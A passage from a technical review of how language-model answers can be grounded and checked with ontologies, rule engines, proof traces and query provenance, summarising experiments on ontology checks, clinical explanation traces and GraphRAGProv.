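Monti and colleagues worried that the models of 2024 were too weak at logic, especially negation, to interpret the objections correctly. That concern is now largely outdated. Yang and colleagues gave models a conclusion and a shuffled list of axioms, half of them irrelevant. The models had to select the axioms that justified the conclusion, simplify them and write a derivation. Software then checked that every step followed from the given axioms or from earlier valid steps.

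For 350 conclusions from SNOMED CT, OpenAI's o4-mini selected axioms that overlapped with the correct set by more than 99%. When the prompt included inference rules, 93% of its derivations were entirely correct. These figures exclude the 17% of responses that didn't follow the required format. The model was also good at recognising when the axioms were insufficient, with an F1 score of about 0.93.

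Irrelevant axioms reduced accuracy much more. In a test without inference rules or examples, increasing the number of irrelevant axioms from one to 20 for each relevant one cut the share of correct derivations from 80% to 56%. Today's models are much stronger than o4-mini, but the result still favours sending a model a short justification rather than the whole ontology. The experiment also suggests that it would be useful to have a model write a proof and software check it. A valid proof shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, whether or not the model reached the conclusion that way.

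### Axioms in the prompt

A simpler approach is to put the ontology in the prompt and leave the reasoning to the model. In a project called OntoTruth, Babaei Giglou and colleagues tried this with the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes and 800 axioms. They put 51 questions about it to six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging in size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. An embedding model scored each answer by its similarity to a reference answer.

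| Model | Question only | With ontology (RDF/XML format) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4 | 55.2 |

The ontology helped every model except the smallest. A prompt that only told the models to focus on pizza raised scores by at most 1.3 points. The ontology's format made a large difference. Llama-3.3-70B scored 55.2 with RDF/XML but only 39.7 with OWL's functional syntax, below its score without any ontology.

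The largest gains were on simple facts about named pizzas, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.2 to 82.3. On the six questions that required combining several conditions, Qwen2.5-72B improved from 33.9 to 45.4, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 46.2 to 36.0. With so few questions, one or two answers could account for much of either change.

Babaei Giglou and colleagues interpret the gains as a reduction in hallucination, but the scores measure similarity, not accuracy. They were computed with text-embedding-3-large, the embedding model that did poorly in Wei and colleagues' test of reversed relations. Some questions had answers specific to the ontology, such as which toppings it treats as disjoint from meat. A model that hasn't seen the ontology can only guess at those, so part of the gain comes from looking up the answer.

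This approach does little to explain answers. The prompt shows which axioms the model received, but nothing links a particular answer to a particular axiom, and no reasoner checks that the answer follows from the axioms.

### Leaving the conclusion to the reasoner

In another design, a symbolic program reaches the conclusion and a language model only puts it into words. The proof then records how the system reached its conclusion, so the model cannot have answered from parametric memory and found support afterwards. Such a system can answer a much narrower range of questions, because it can only reach conclusions that its rules and data allow.

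*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, 2026) applies this design to suspected dengue, malaria and influenza. An earlier system, described in *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026), scores each disease for each patient. The explanation engine takes those scores as given and applies explicit rules to the patient's data. One rule recommends a test if important evidence is missing and an approved list contains a test for it. For every step, the engine records the premises, rule, conclusion and reason.

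The engine distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that was collected but doesn't count towards a disease. For one patient with suspected dengue, the engine recorded a low white-cell count as observed, even though it had no weight in the dengue score. Results from two specific dengue tests were missing, so the engine could recommend a test from the approved list.

The October 2026 version covered 6,720 patients and 20,160 traces, one for each patient and disease. Every trace had all the required fields. A November version expanded the audit to 11,289 patients and 33,867 traces. Das also planted 450 faults in traces, such as false premises and unknown rules. A validator caught all of them and accepted all 90 unaltered traces.

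Das states that these results establish auditability, not clinical correctness. "Proof" here means a record of the rules applied, and no independent prover has verified the rules. In the October data, 3,036 of about a million rows had a measurement marked as observed in one place and missing in another, even though every trace was complete. Clinicians reviewed the recommendation policy but did not assess whether the explanations improved decisions.

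In another experiment, Das changed the engine so that it treated some partly encoded evidence as missing. The recommendations changed in 20 of 90 traces. In ten dengue traces, the engine dropped an urgent review and added advice to rest and drink fluids. Replaying the rules showed that the engine had stopped counting a warning sign as observed. The new advice followed correctly from the wrong premises, so an auditor could find the fault from the trace only by comparing the premises with the patient's data.

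The engine can pass its conclusions to a language model for rewording, but Das tested only a fixed program that generates the reports. The evidence on rewording comes from other work.

### Robot explanations

Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, measured the effects of having a language model rewrite an ontology's output. A robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 computer-drive cases, and the person rechecked any case the robot was unsure about. The researchers recorded 18 runs, all with the same person, and compared every pair, for a total of 153 comparisons.

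For each run, the system recorded the time taken, the number of tasks and the number of times the robot was unsure, which it called the "cost". Rules then derived which run was faster or had the lower "cost". They also classified a run as typical if all three values fell within the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of the runs.

The baseline was ACXON, an existing algorithm that joins the stored facts into stilted but accurate text. The new method gave that text to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with instructions to make it shorter and simpler while keeping the meaning. The researchers tested three levels of detail:

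| Measure | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, ACXON | 28 | 742 | 1,789 |
| Words, language model | 19 | 105 | 132 |
| Reading ease, ACXON | 87.0 | 67.6 | 48.2 |
| Reading ease, language model | 86.3 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| Similarity to ACXON's text | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The rewritten text was much easier to use. At 150 words a minute, listening to the most detailed comparison would take about 12 minutes in ACXON's version and under a minute in the model's. One rewrite went badly wrong, running to 941 words with a reading-ease score of −147. The study did not test whether people understood the rewritten explanations better.

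The evidence that the model preserved the meaning is weak. The similarity score compares how often words appear in the two texts and ignores their order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would score a perfect 1. Much of what the model left out of the longest texts may have been repetition, but the score can't show whether it also left out an important fact.

The text also leaves out part of the reasoning. In the paper's example, the explanation describes one plan as atypical and lists its time, tasks and cost, but doesn't state which of those values fell outside the usual range. Readers can check the figures, but they would need the rule and the ranges to reconstruct the classification.

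### Putting a proof into words

Lera-Leri and colleagues give the language model the reasons for a conclusion and the connections between those reasons. Their system explains schedules and degree plans. It uses mathematical constraints instead of an ontology, but its central tool is also a minimal set of conflicting statements.

In their example, a student asks why Programming Fundamentals isn't in the fourth of six semesters. The software adds the student's preference as a constraint, along with a requirement that the new plan be at least as good as the original. A solver then looks for a plan that meets all the constraints. If it finds one, the student's alternative is at least as good. If it finds none, it extracts a minimal conflict.

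Here, the conflict comes from the timetable. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn. Students must first take one of two other courses, both of which run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. A student who took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, a spring semester, could take one of those courses in semester 6 at the earliest. Operating Systems Programming would then have to wait until semester 7, but the programme has only six semesters.

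The software uses a template to turn each constraint into a sentence and links constraints that share a decision, such as when to take a course. It then gives this "graph of reasons" to a language model. The graph of a minimal conflict is always connected, because if it split into two unrelated parts, each part could be satisfied separately and there would be no conflict. Lera-Leri and colleagues report that explanations written from the graph included more of the relevant reasons and had fewer errors than those written without it.

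A language model can explain a proof inaccurately even when the proof it is given is correct. *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025) tested this with 275 steps from solutions to a number puzzle. The model's explanations of short, trivial steps were often imprecise, and it sometimes reasoned more than these steps required and added false statements.

A language model may omit something critical when it explains an answer, and templates avoid this problem. In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, Colombo and Ceri (2025) analyse a set of business rules in advance to find the patterns of reasoning the rules can produce, and prepare text for each pattern. They tested the approach on rules from Italy's central bank, and report that the explanations are comparable in quality to a language model's and are guaranteed to be correct and complete. The method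 also keeps confidential data away from outside providers. However, it needs a fixed set of rules and can't answer follow-up questions as a language model can.

If a system uses a language model for the wording, software should check that every claim in the text appears in the proof and that every premise the reader needs appears in the text. Das proposes a partial version of this check for clinical reports, in which every number must come from the patient's facts and every action from the approved policy. This would catch an invented dose or test. It would miss two correct numbers attached to the wrong measurements, so the software also has to check what each number refers to.

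## How often ontology checks are right

An ontology check can pass a wrong answer, as the drug ontology did with the claim that amoxicillin treats influenza. It can also flag a correct answer, and a model that receives the flag may then replace the answer with a wrong one. Developers usually report only the accuracy of the whole system, which hides both kinds of error. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, counted the two kinds separately.

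Their October 2026 study is about agents, meaning language models that can query a graph. An agent writes a SPARQL query, runs it, looks at the result, and submits rows of identifiers and values as its answer. The check covers the query and the items that match it, not the model's prose. This avoids the translation errors that affect FAITH, but the results may not hold for checks on written answers.

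### Three questions about Dublin

The paper illustrates the possible outcomes with a small invented ontology. In this ontology, anything with a birth date is a person, no person is a city, and "birthplace" links a person to a place. The data also include Dublin's population, but the ontology doesn't declare a "population" relation.

| Question | What the query looks up | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
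| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Flag: a city can't have a birth date | Caught error |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flag: "population" is undeclared | False alarm |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Pass | Missed error |

The query for a birth date also returns nothing, so the agent could detect that error without an ontology. The query about the founder is more dangerous because it returns real people and all its types fit the ontology.

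The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. A check is useful only if its catch rate is well above its false-alarm rate, because a program that flagged 17% of answers at random would have a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of about 17% each.

### How the study worked

The main tests used part of UniProt, a public database of proteins. Orzechowski and colleagues compared checks built from three sources:

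- The curated ontology is the one UniProt publishes, which they used unchanged.
- The data-derived ontology is a summary of which classes and relations occur together in the data. It allows any pattern that occurs at least five times.
- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the model-written ontologies from the same summary and a sample of items from each class.

Claude might have memorized UniProt's published ontology, so the researchers also had it write three ontologies from a summary with the identifiers renamed and the text values hidden.

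The same software turned every ontology into checks. It tested whether the items in a query had the types that the domain and range axioms require, whether any item had to belong to two incompatible classes, and whether the ontology declared every class and relation in the query. It used a closed-world reading, so it would flag a query for a stage play's director instead of inferring that the play is a film.

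Seven models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open-weight models) each answered 210 test questions three times. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the software could check. The researchers generated the questions from templates and paired each with a correct query, so they could score every answer automatically.

The stronger models made few errors, so the researchers also added faults to correct queries. This produced 9,753 faults that changed the answer. They used 3,630 correct queries as controls. Some faults used invented identifiers. Others swapped one class, relation or item for another, or changed the question's meaning, for example by asking for the maximum instead of the minimum.

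Before running any test question, the researchers registered their main claims, the statistical tests and the smallest differences they would count as important. For the main comparisons between ontologies, the threshold was five percentage points. Registration prevents researchers from choosing their claims after seeing the results. This registration covered only certain comparisons on UniProt, and the catch and false-alarm rates on real answers are exploratory.

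### Results on real answers

| Method | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Flag any query that returns nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |

Flagging answers with the curated ontology was hardly better than flagging them at random. Of the answers it flagged, 17.1% were wrong, compared with the 15.5% or so expected from random flagging, which is the share of all answers that were wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.3 to 6.3 percentage points, so the check may have had no advantage.

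Among 1,000 answers with that error rate, 155 would be wrong. The curated ontology would flag 29 of those and 142 correct ones. The data-derived ontology would flag 13 wrong answers and 30 correct ones. Its warnings are more often right, but it misses more than nine in ten errors, so passing its check is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

The masked model-written ontologies were similar, catching 5.0% of wrong answers and flagging 1.8% of correct ones. Those written from the unmasked summary varied more. Two drafts caught less than 9% of errors, while the third caught 43.4% but also flagged 24.3% of correct answers. An owner who generates an ontology this way should test the draft before using it.

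Orzechowski and colleagues cite Google's rule that automated warnings in code review must have an effective false-positive rate below 10% as a benchmark for tolerable error. By a comparable measure, 83% of the flags from the curated ontology and 70% of those from the data-derived ontology were false alarms.

### Errors that fit the ontology

The artificial faults show more clearly which errors the checks can detect. The "random flags" column gives the catch rate of a program that flags queries at random, but flags as many as the curated ontology does.

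| Fault | Query returned nothing | Curated caught | Data-derived caught | Masked model-written caught | Random flags caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 48.1% |
| Swap for a different type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
| Swap for an item of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Change of meaning | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.9% |

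All three sources missed all 245 changes of meaning. If a user asks for the longest protein and the query finds the shortest, it uses the same classes and relations as the correct query, so no domain, range or disjointness axiom can distinguish the two.

Two annotators examined 64 real errors that no check had flagged, and agreed on the kind of error in 41. In 21 of those, the query took the wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it had the wrong filter or scope. The annotators judged that a structural check could have detected almost none of the missed errors, even with a correct ontology. Better axioms would therefore reduce false alarms but leave most of these errors undetected.

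The artificial faults also returned empty results far more often than real errors did. Flagging any query that returned nothing caught 79.2% of artificial faults, with no false alarms, but only 2.5% of real errors. An agent can see an empty result and try another query before it answers, so the remaining errors usually return something plausible.

### Why the checks flagged correct answers

Orzechowski and colleagues switched on the curated ontology's checks in stages. Checks on class membership alone caught 3.1% of wrong answers and flagged 0.6% of correct ones. Adding the domain and range checks raised the catch rate to 8.0% and the false-alarm rate to 8.8%. Requiring the ontology to declare every term raised them to 18.9% and 16.8%. This last requirement caused the most false alarms, but without it the checks would miss many more errors.

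Disjointness axioms, which textbook refutations rely on heavily, flagged no answers beyond those that other checks had already flagged. This was true for both the curated ontology, which declares seven pairs of disjoint classes, and the masked model-written ontologies, which had between 73 and 759 pairs.

The two annotators also examined 32 false alarms from the curated ontologies of four public graphs and agreed on the cause of 28. An undeclared term caused 17 of these, as in the example of Dublin's population. A closed-world reading caused the other 11, where the data didn't state an item's type explicitly.

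Published ontologies can also contradict their own data. UniProt's ontology requires values of the "maximum" property to be floating-point numbers, but all 139 values in the data are integers. It also limits five properties to one value per item, but some items have two different values for these properties. For four of the properties, this affects 3,859 citations. The annotators attributed none of the 28 false alarms to such contradictions, which suggests that contradictions matter less than omissions.

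The curated ontology for Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, omits four properties that the data use between 15,032 and 90,295 times each. Its checks flagged 23.2% to 63.0% of correct answers, depending on the model. On a private graph, 94.2% of triples used an identifier that differed from the ontology's own, mostly because someone had renamed a term, and the check flagged 56.3% to 72.8% of correct answers. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to the data, that share rose to between 69.7% and 85.1%, possibly because more of the ontology's axioms then applied to the data.

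These mismatches are an old problem. *Weaving the Pedantic Web* (Hogan, Harth and colleagues, 2010) found that 14.3% of 12.5 million triples crawled from the web in 2009 used properties with no definition anywhere in the crawl, and 8.1% used undefined classes. Some were simple mistakes. The blogging site LiveJournal used "image" instead of the vocabulary's "img" in about 140,000 triples.

Data owners have long used ontology axioms to find errors in their data. *Test-driven Evaluation of Linked Data Quality* (Kontokostas, Westphal and colleagues, 2014) describes how to turn axioms into SPARQL queries that look for violations, such as an item that belongs to two disjoint classes. An engineer who runs these tests can investigate each violation and correct the data. A check on an agent's answer instead treats a violation as an error in the query, although the fault may lie in the ontology or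 the data. It would make sense to run the data tests before checking answers, and to fix or disable any axiom that the data often violate.

### What happened after a flag

A false alarm harms an agent's accuracy only if the agent then changes its correct answer, and the agents rarely did. When the curated ontology flagged an answer, the agent received a message describing the violation and could try once more. The agents fixed 28 of the flagged wrong answers (28.3%) and changed five of the flagged correct answers (1.0%) to wrong ones, for a net gain of 23 correct answers out of 3,383. After flags from the data-derived ontology, they fixed three answers and made one correct answer wrong.

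False alarms mainly caused extra work. A retry after a flag from the curated ontology used a median of about 66,000 tokens and took 46 seconds. False alarms would do more harm if the system showed the flags to a person, because about five in six of the curated ontology's flags would cast doubt on a correct answer.

Correction loops such as Monti and colleagues' depend on telling the model what is wrong. In this study, a specific message fixed 28.3% of the flagged errors, while a generic request to check the answer again fixed 20.2%. But the specific message also corrupted slightly more correct answers, and the registered comparison found no clear difference in overall accuracy, with an estimated benefit of 0.2 points per flagged answer (interval −3.2 to 3.1). The researchers had expected this test to be inconclusive, so it limits the likely size of any benefit but does not rule one out.

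Each agent's own model also judged the agent's answers. Unlike the ontology checks, the model was given the question, as well as the query, its results and the answer. It caught 40.3% of wrong answers and flagged 16.2% of correct ones. Its flags were right 31.3% of the time, about twice as often as random flags would be.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 served as judges on the artificial faults and caught all 41 changes of meaning they were given. Catching such changes is the clearest advantage of reading the question, because a checker that hasn't read it can't notice that the user wanted the maximum and the query returned the minimum.

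The agents became less accurate when they acted on the judge's flags, fixing 40 wrong answers but making 83 correct ones wrong. Each flag included a reason, and a plausible but mistaken reason may be more persuasive than a report of an undeclared term. The judge therefore seems better suited to choosing answers for a person to review than to triggering automatic corrections. It also needs a model call for every answer.

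An ontology can help earlier, when it is included in the agent's prompt. Agents given the data-derived ontology were 2.1 points more accurate on average than those given the curated one. Weaker models benefited most. Gemma-4-31B, for example, scored 15.7% with no ontology, 44.4% with the curated one and 52.7% with the data-derived one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored between 95% and 96% in all three conditions.

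Using the same ontology in the prompt and the check may weaken the check. The catch rate of the check based on the curated ontology was 14.3 points lower for agents prompted with that ontology than for agents prompted with the data-derived one. The curated prompt had probably already helped agents avoid the errors the check could detect.

### How far the results extend

In the registered tests on artificial faults, the curated ontology's false-alarm rate was 8.6 points higher than the data-derived ontology's and 15.7 points higher than the average for the masked model-written ones. Both differences exceeded the five-point margin. The data-derived ontology's detection rate for swaps between types was also 22.3 points higher.

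Part of the data-derived ontology's advantage comes from the test's design, as Orzechowski and colleagues acknowledge. The ontology is built from the same graph that the agents query, so it can't flag any pattern that occurs there at least five times. The researchers also used its map of connected classes and relations to choose the swaps, so nearly all the swaps produced patterns missing from the ontology. Its higher catch rate came from swaps between distant terms. For closely related terms, the difference was 1.3 points and may have been due to chance.

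The registered claims cover only one graph and one set of template-based questions. Exploratory tests on Rhea showed a similar pattern of false alarms, but the data-derived ontology's advantage as context did not appear there. Nobody outside the team can reproduce the results on the private graph.

Results for model-written ontologies depend heavily on which model wrote the ontology. On UniProt's artificial tests, ontologies written by Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged an average of 10.3% of correct queries, while those written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B flagged about 60%.

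The curated ontology did better on human-written questions about UniProt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only 11.8% of 170 such questions correctly. The ontology caught 34.3% of the model's errors, and its flags were right 8.7 percentage points more often than random ones. On 101 human-written questions about Rhea, however, its flags were no better than random. The usefulness of a check can therefore vary between graphs, even with the same model.

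### The Ontology-based Query Check

An earlier study, *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024), reports much more favourable results. It introduced the Ontology-based Query Check, which tests a model's SPARQL query against an ontology's rules. If the query breaks a rule, the software sends the model an explanation and asks for a repair, up to three times. Accuracy rose from 42.88% to 72.55%. Another 8% of answers were "unknown", so about a fifth were still wrong. Allemang and Sequeda acknowledge that the check uses a closed-world reading, but they do not report a false-alarm rate.

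Orzechowski and colleagues ran the printed rules on their UniProt answers. The full set of eight rules flagged 87.8% of wrong answers and 90.2% of correct ones, which is worse than flagging at random. The first six rules alone did better, flagging 34.8% of wrong answers and 22.1% of correct ones.

Both findings can hold because the ontology fitted the data much better in the earlier study. Its 43 questions came from an insurance benchmark that Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob built around a database of 13 tables (*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, 2023). The benchmark includes an ontology and mappings that translate the tables into the ontology's terms. A correct query should therefore not need terms that the ontology doesn't declare, which were the most common cause of false alarms in the later audit.

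The model in the earlier study also made more errors. It got 57% of its first answers wrong, so even random flags would be right 57% of the time. If the curated UniProt check had the same catch and false-alarm rates in that study, about 60% of its flags would be right, compared with 17% in the later study, even though the check would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The UniProt agents could also run queries and correct obvious failures before answering, whereas GPT-4 in the insurance benchmark wrote a query from a single prompt without seeing the result. Some of the earlier gain may also have come from the extra attempts, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much the flags contributed.

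Research on SQL, the standard language for querying tables, shows that a correction method can help a weak system but harm a strong one. In *ErrorLLM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method, SHARE, on two systems. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.87% to 64.14% but lowered the stronger OpenSearch-SQL's from 71.38% to 66.10%. Their own method trains a model to detect particular types of error before changing anything. It improved both systems, though the stronger one gained less than one percentage point.

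Studies also disagree about a check whose schema comes from the data. *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system became less accurate without its validator, but in Orzechowski and colleagues' test, the validator's flags were slightly less accurate than random ones. SPARQL-LLM also uses the validator to find syntax errors and queries that fail to run, which the UniProt agents could discover for themselves. Developers deciding whether to add a check should therefore test it on answers from the agent that will use it, and compare it with simply retrying queries that return nothing.

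## Answers computed by a graph query, with a record of the facts used

The UniProt agents found their answers by writing queries, and a query can also explain the answer. If the system reports the database's result unchanged, the answer comes from stored facts, and the database can record which ones it used. The model's parametric memory can still affect the answer, but only through the query, or through the graph if a model built it.

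Models now write good but far from perfect queries. At the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 challenge, eight systems answered 50 questions about DBpedia and 50 about a private company's undocumented graph. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* that their winning system, which used GPT-5.2, scored an F1 of 0.72 on the English DBpedia questions and 0.85 on the English company questions. The runner-up scored 0.61 and 0.64. The company graph had only 13 classes and 30 properties, which gave the model fewer chances to make mistakes. Newer models would probably do better on both graphs.

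Many faulty queries run without an error message. In *GGC*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to write queries about films, and about 90% of its queries were correct. Of the errors, 77.7% were semantic, meaning the query didn't match the question, and 21.07% were syntax errors, which a database would report.

One way to avoid such errors is to prepare the queries in advance. De Silva does this to explain runs of AI workflows. Software generates a library of questions with matching queries, and a language model uses those queries to retrieve records and write an explanation. The system can retrieve only what the library's queries cover, and a model again produces the final wording.

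### Why-provenance and how-provenance

Why-provenance lists the sets of stored facts that could produce a result, where each set is enough by itself. *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2026) treats these sets as a standard explanation of a query result. How-provenance also records how the query combined the facts, using a polynomial over their identifiers. Multiplication means that the query used facts together, and addition means that it found alternative derivations.

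Suppose a user asks for films by Hungarian directors, and the query accepts either birth or citizenship as evidence. The graph contains three relevant facts:

- id1: The Lantern Ferry, directed by, Ines Varga
- id2: Ines Varga, born in, Hungary
- id3: Ines Varga, citizen of, Hungary

The database returns The Lantern Ferry with the polynomial

id1 × id2 + id1 × id3

The why-provenance is {{id1, id2}, {id1, id3}}. To find out what happens when an editor withdraws a fact, replace its identifier with 0 and the others with 1:

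| Fact withdrawn | Value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| id2 (birth) | 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | id1 × id3 |
| id3 (citizenship) | 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 | id1 × id2 |
| id1 (director) | 0 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 0 | Nothing |

The answer requires id1 and at least one of id2 and id3. Factoring the polynomial into id1 × (id2 + id3) makes this easy to see, while a flat list of the three facts would not show it.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced this algebra in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). It follows the rules of arithmetic without subtraction: order and grouping don't matter within a sum or a product, multiplication distributes over addition, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. They proved that the usual ways of rearranging a database query leave its result unchanged only if the annotations on the data obey these rules.

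In one of their examples, a result has the polynomial 2s² + rs. The query derived it in three ways, two of which used fact s twice, while the third used r and s. The why-provenance, {{s}, {r, s}}, loses these counts. Its sets can also be larger than necessary, unlike the justifications a reasoner extracts. Here it includes {r, s}, although s alone is sufficient. The sets are enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether an answer still holds after a fact is withdrawn, but the polynomial is more useful when the number of derivations matters.

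Provenance can also help to estimate how probable an answer is when the facts themselves are uncertain. *SPARQLcirc* (Wu, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug-interaction graph in which two three-step routes lead from aspirin to omeprazole, with probabilities of 0.680 and 0.471. Both routes end with the same interaction, which has a probability of 0.85, so the probability that at least one route holds is 0.774. A reader might wrongly treat the routes as independent, which would give 1 − (1 − 0.680)(1 − 0.471) = 0.831. The figure of 0.774 is itself correct only if the individual facts are independent, which they may not be if they come from the same unreliable page.

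An ordinary SPARQL database can produce these polynomials. *Native Provenance Computation for Federated and Non-Federated SPARQL Queries* (Asma, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes NPCS, which rewrites a query so that the database returns a polynomial with each answer. Every triple first needs an identifier. The rewriting adds only around 10% to the running time. NPCS doesn't cover queries that follow a relation through any number of steps, such as a search for all of a company's indirect subsidiaries. Wu and colleagues' method covers these queries if the starting point is known.

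### GraphRAGProv

The polynomial shows which triples produced an answer, but a reader may also want to know where the triples came from. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, built a system that creates a graph from text and keeps every statement linked to its source. It works in five steps:

1. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads a passage, writes triples, and quotes the words that support each subject, relation and object. From "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director", it can produce "Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese", although the sentence doesn't contain the word "nationality".
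2. A conventional program finds each quotation in the passage and stores its exact position. If it can't find one, it asks the model for a correction.
3. The software gives each extracted triple its own identifier. If two passages yield the same triple, the graph keeps both copies.
4. The same language model translates a question into SPARQL. The database runs the query, and NPCS supplies the polynomial.
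5. The reader selects an identifier in the polynomial and sees the stored statement, with the supporting words highlighted in the passage.

For a question about the film *Kafr Kasem*, the database returns "Lebanese" with the polynomial id1 × id2. The product means that the answer needs two statements, one naming Alaouié as the film's director and one giving Alaouié's nationality. The reader can open either statement, or edit the query and see how the answer and polynomial change.

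Because the graph keeps both copies of a repeated triple, a fact with two sources appears in the polynomial as two alternatives. If one passage proves unreliable, the other still supports the answer. But if one passage was copied from the other, the two provide little more evidence than one, and the polynomial doesn't show that copying occurred.

GraphRAGProv has no fallback when a query returns nothing. An earlier system, KAG, searches the text in such cases. By KAG's own figures, which El Amrani and Galárraga cite, it answered from retrieved parts of its graph in only 33%, 34% and 18% of cases on three benchmarks. A fallback gives more users an answer, but the extra answers come from a text search, so they have no record of a query computing them.

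El Amrani and Galárraga tested 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts:

| Stage reached | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| Query ran | 200 | 198 |
| Database returned an answer | 193 | 134 |
| Software decoded the polynomial | 193 | 118 |
| Complete trace to the text | 193 | 118 |

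In all 311 cases where the software decoded a polynomial, every identifier led to a stored statement and matching source words. The failures happened before that point. On MuSiQue, 64 queries ran but returned nothing, and another 16 returned an answer without a decoded polynomial. The table counts traces, not correct answers.

These figures don't predict performance on unseen questions. The model had the question, the expected answer and the benchmark's reasoning evidence both when it built the graph and when it wrote the query. It also worked only from passages that the benchmark had marked as relevant, so the test didn't measure whether it could find them. Even with this help, the system produced no complete trace for 82 of the 200 MuSiQue questions.

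Access to the answers also weakens the evidence for faithfulness. A model that knows the answer can write a statement or a query that leads to it. The trace then accurately records how the database computed the answer, even though the model shaped the graph or the query to fit that answer. This resembles post-rationalisation, except that it happens before the database produces the answer. A model could do the same whenever it remembers the answer from training, even if the benchmark doesn't supply it.

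### Correct answers with faulty traces

El Amrani and Galárraga inspected several traces by hand. When asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from, the system correctly answers "India", and the trace leads to the word "Indian" at the recorded position in the source. But the word describes the film, not its director. The program that checks quotations accepted the quotation because the word was there, and only someone who read the sentence could see that it didn't support the statement.

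Another question is when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The system correctly returns 1986, and the source supports both statements in the trace. However, the query never establishes that the company, Acornsoft, published the game, so the trace omits a fact that the answer depends on. If an editor changed the game's publisher in the graph, the query would still return 1986. The model may have taken the publisher's name from the evidence it was given or from parametric memory.

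Both answers would pass an accuracy test. Anyone who relies on the trace needs to check the source sentence in the first case and the query in the second. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such faults are.

The traces can also expose errors in a benchmark. MuSiQue lists two supporting passages for a question about the river that the Caledon flows into, but the trace shows that one passage contains both necessary relations. A test that required citing both passages would have penalized an explanation that cited only that one, even though it was sufficient.

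### Why an answer is missing

In a third case, the system returned nothing when asked for the birth date of Aldobrandino's father. The graph contained both the family relation and the date, but each used a different identifier for the father, so the query couldn't connect them. An empty result has no polynomial, so El Amrani and Galárraga found the fault by inspecting the graph and the query directly.

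Graph queries written by a language model often return nothing. Zhang and Tsuda (2026), in *SAGA*, measured how often this happened on five sets of Wikidata questions with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. With an earlier method, 22.2% to 75.5% of queries returned nothing. Their own method, which hides properties that don't fit an item's type while the model is writing the query, reduced the range to 15.6%–49.3%. A user who gets an empty result can't tell whether the fact is false, the graph lacks it, or the query is wrong.

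Why-not provenance explains a missing answer by listing the ways the query could have produced it and where each one failed. *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) illustrates this with a table of trains between four cities and a query for pairs of cities connected by exactly one change but not by a direct train. To explain why Seattle to New York isn't in the result, the software tries each of the four cities as the place to change, and each attempt fails because the table lacks at least one of the trains needed. Changing in Washington, for example, fails because there is no train from Seattle to Washington and none from Washington to New York.

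*First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) shows that if a query only looks for facts that are present, an explanation of why an answer is missing always ends in facts missing from the database. The method treats facts absent from the database as false and considers only values already in the database or the query, because otherwise the list of possible derivations could be endless.

For Aldobrandino's father, the list would include two near misses, one identifier with the family relation but no birth date and another with the birth date but no family relation. Together, they would suggest that the graph has two entries for the same person. The first alone would wrongly suggest that the date was missing from the graph.

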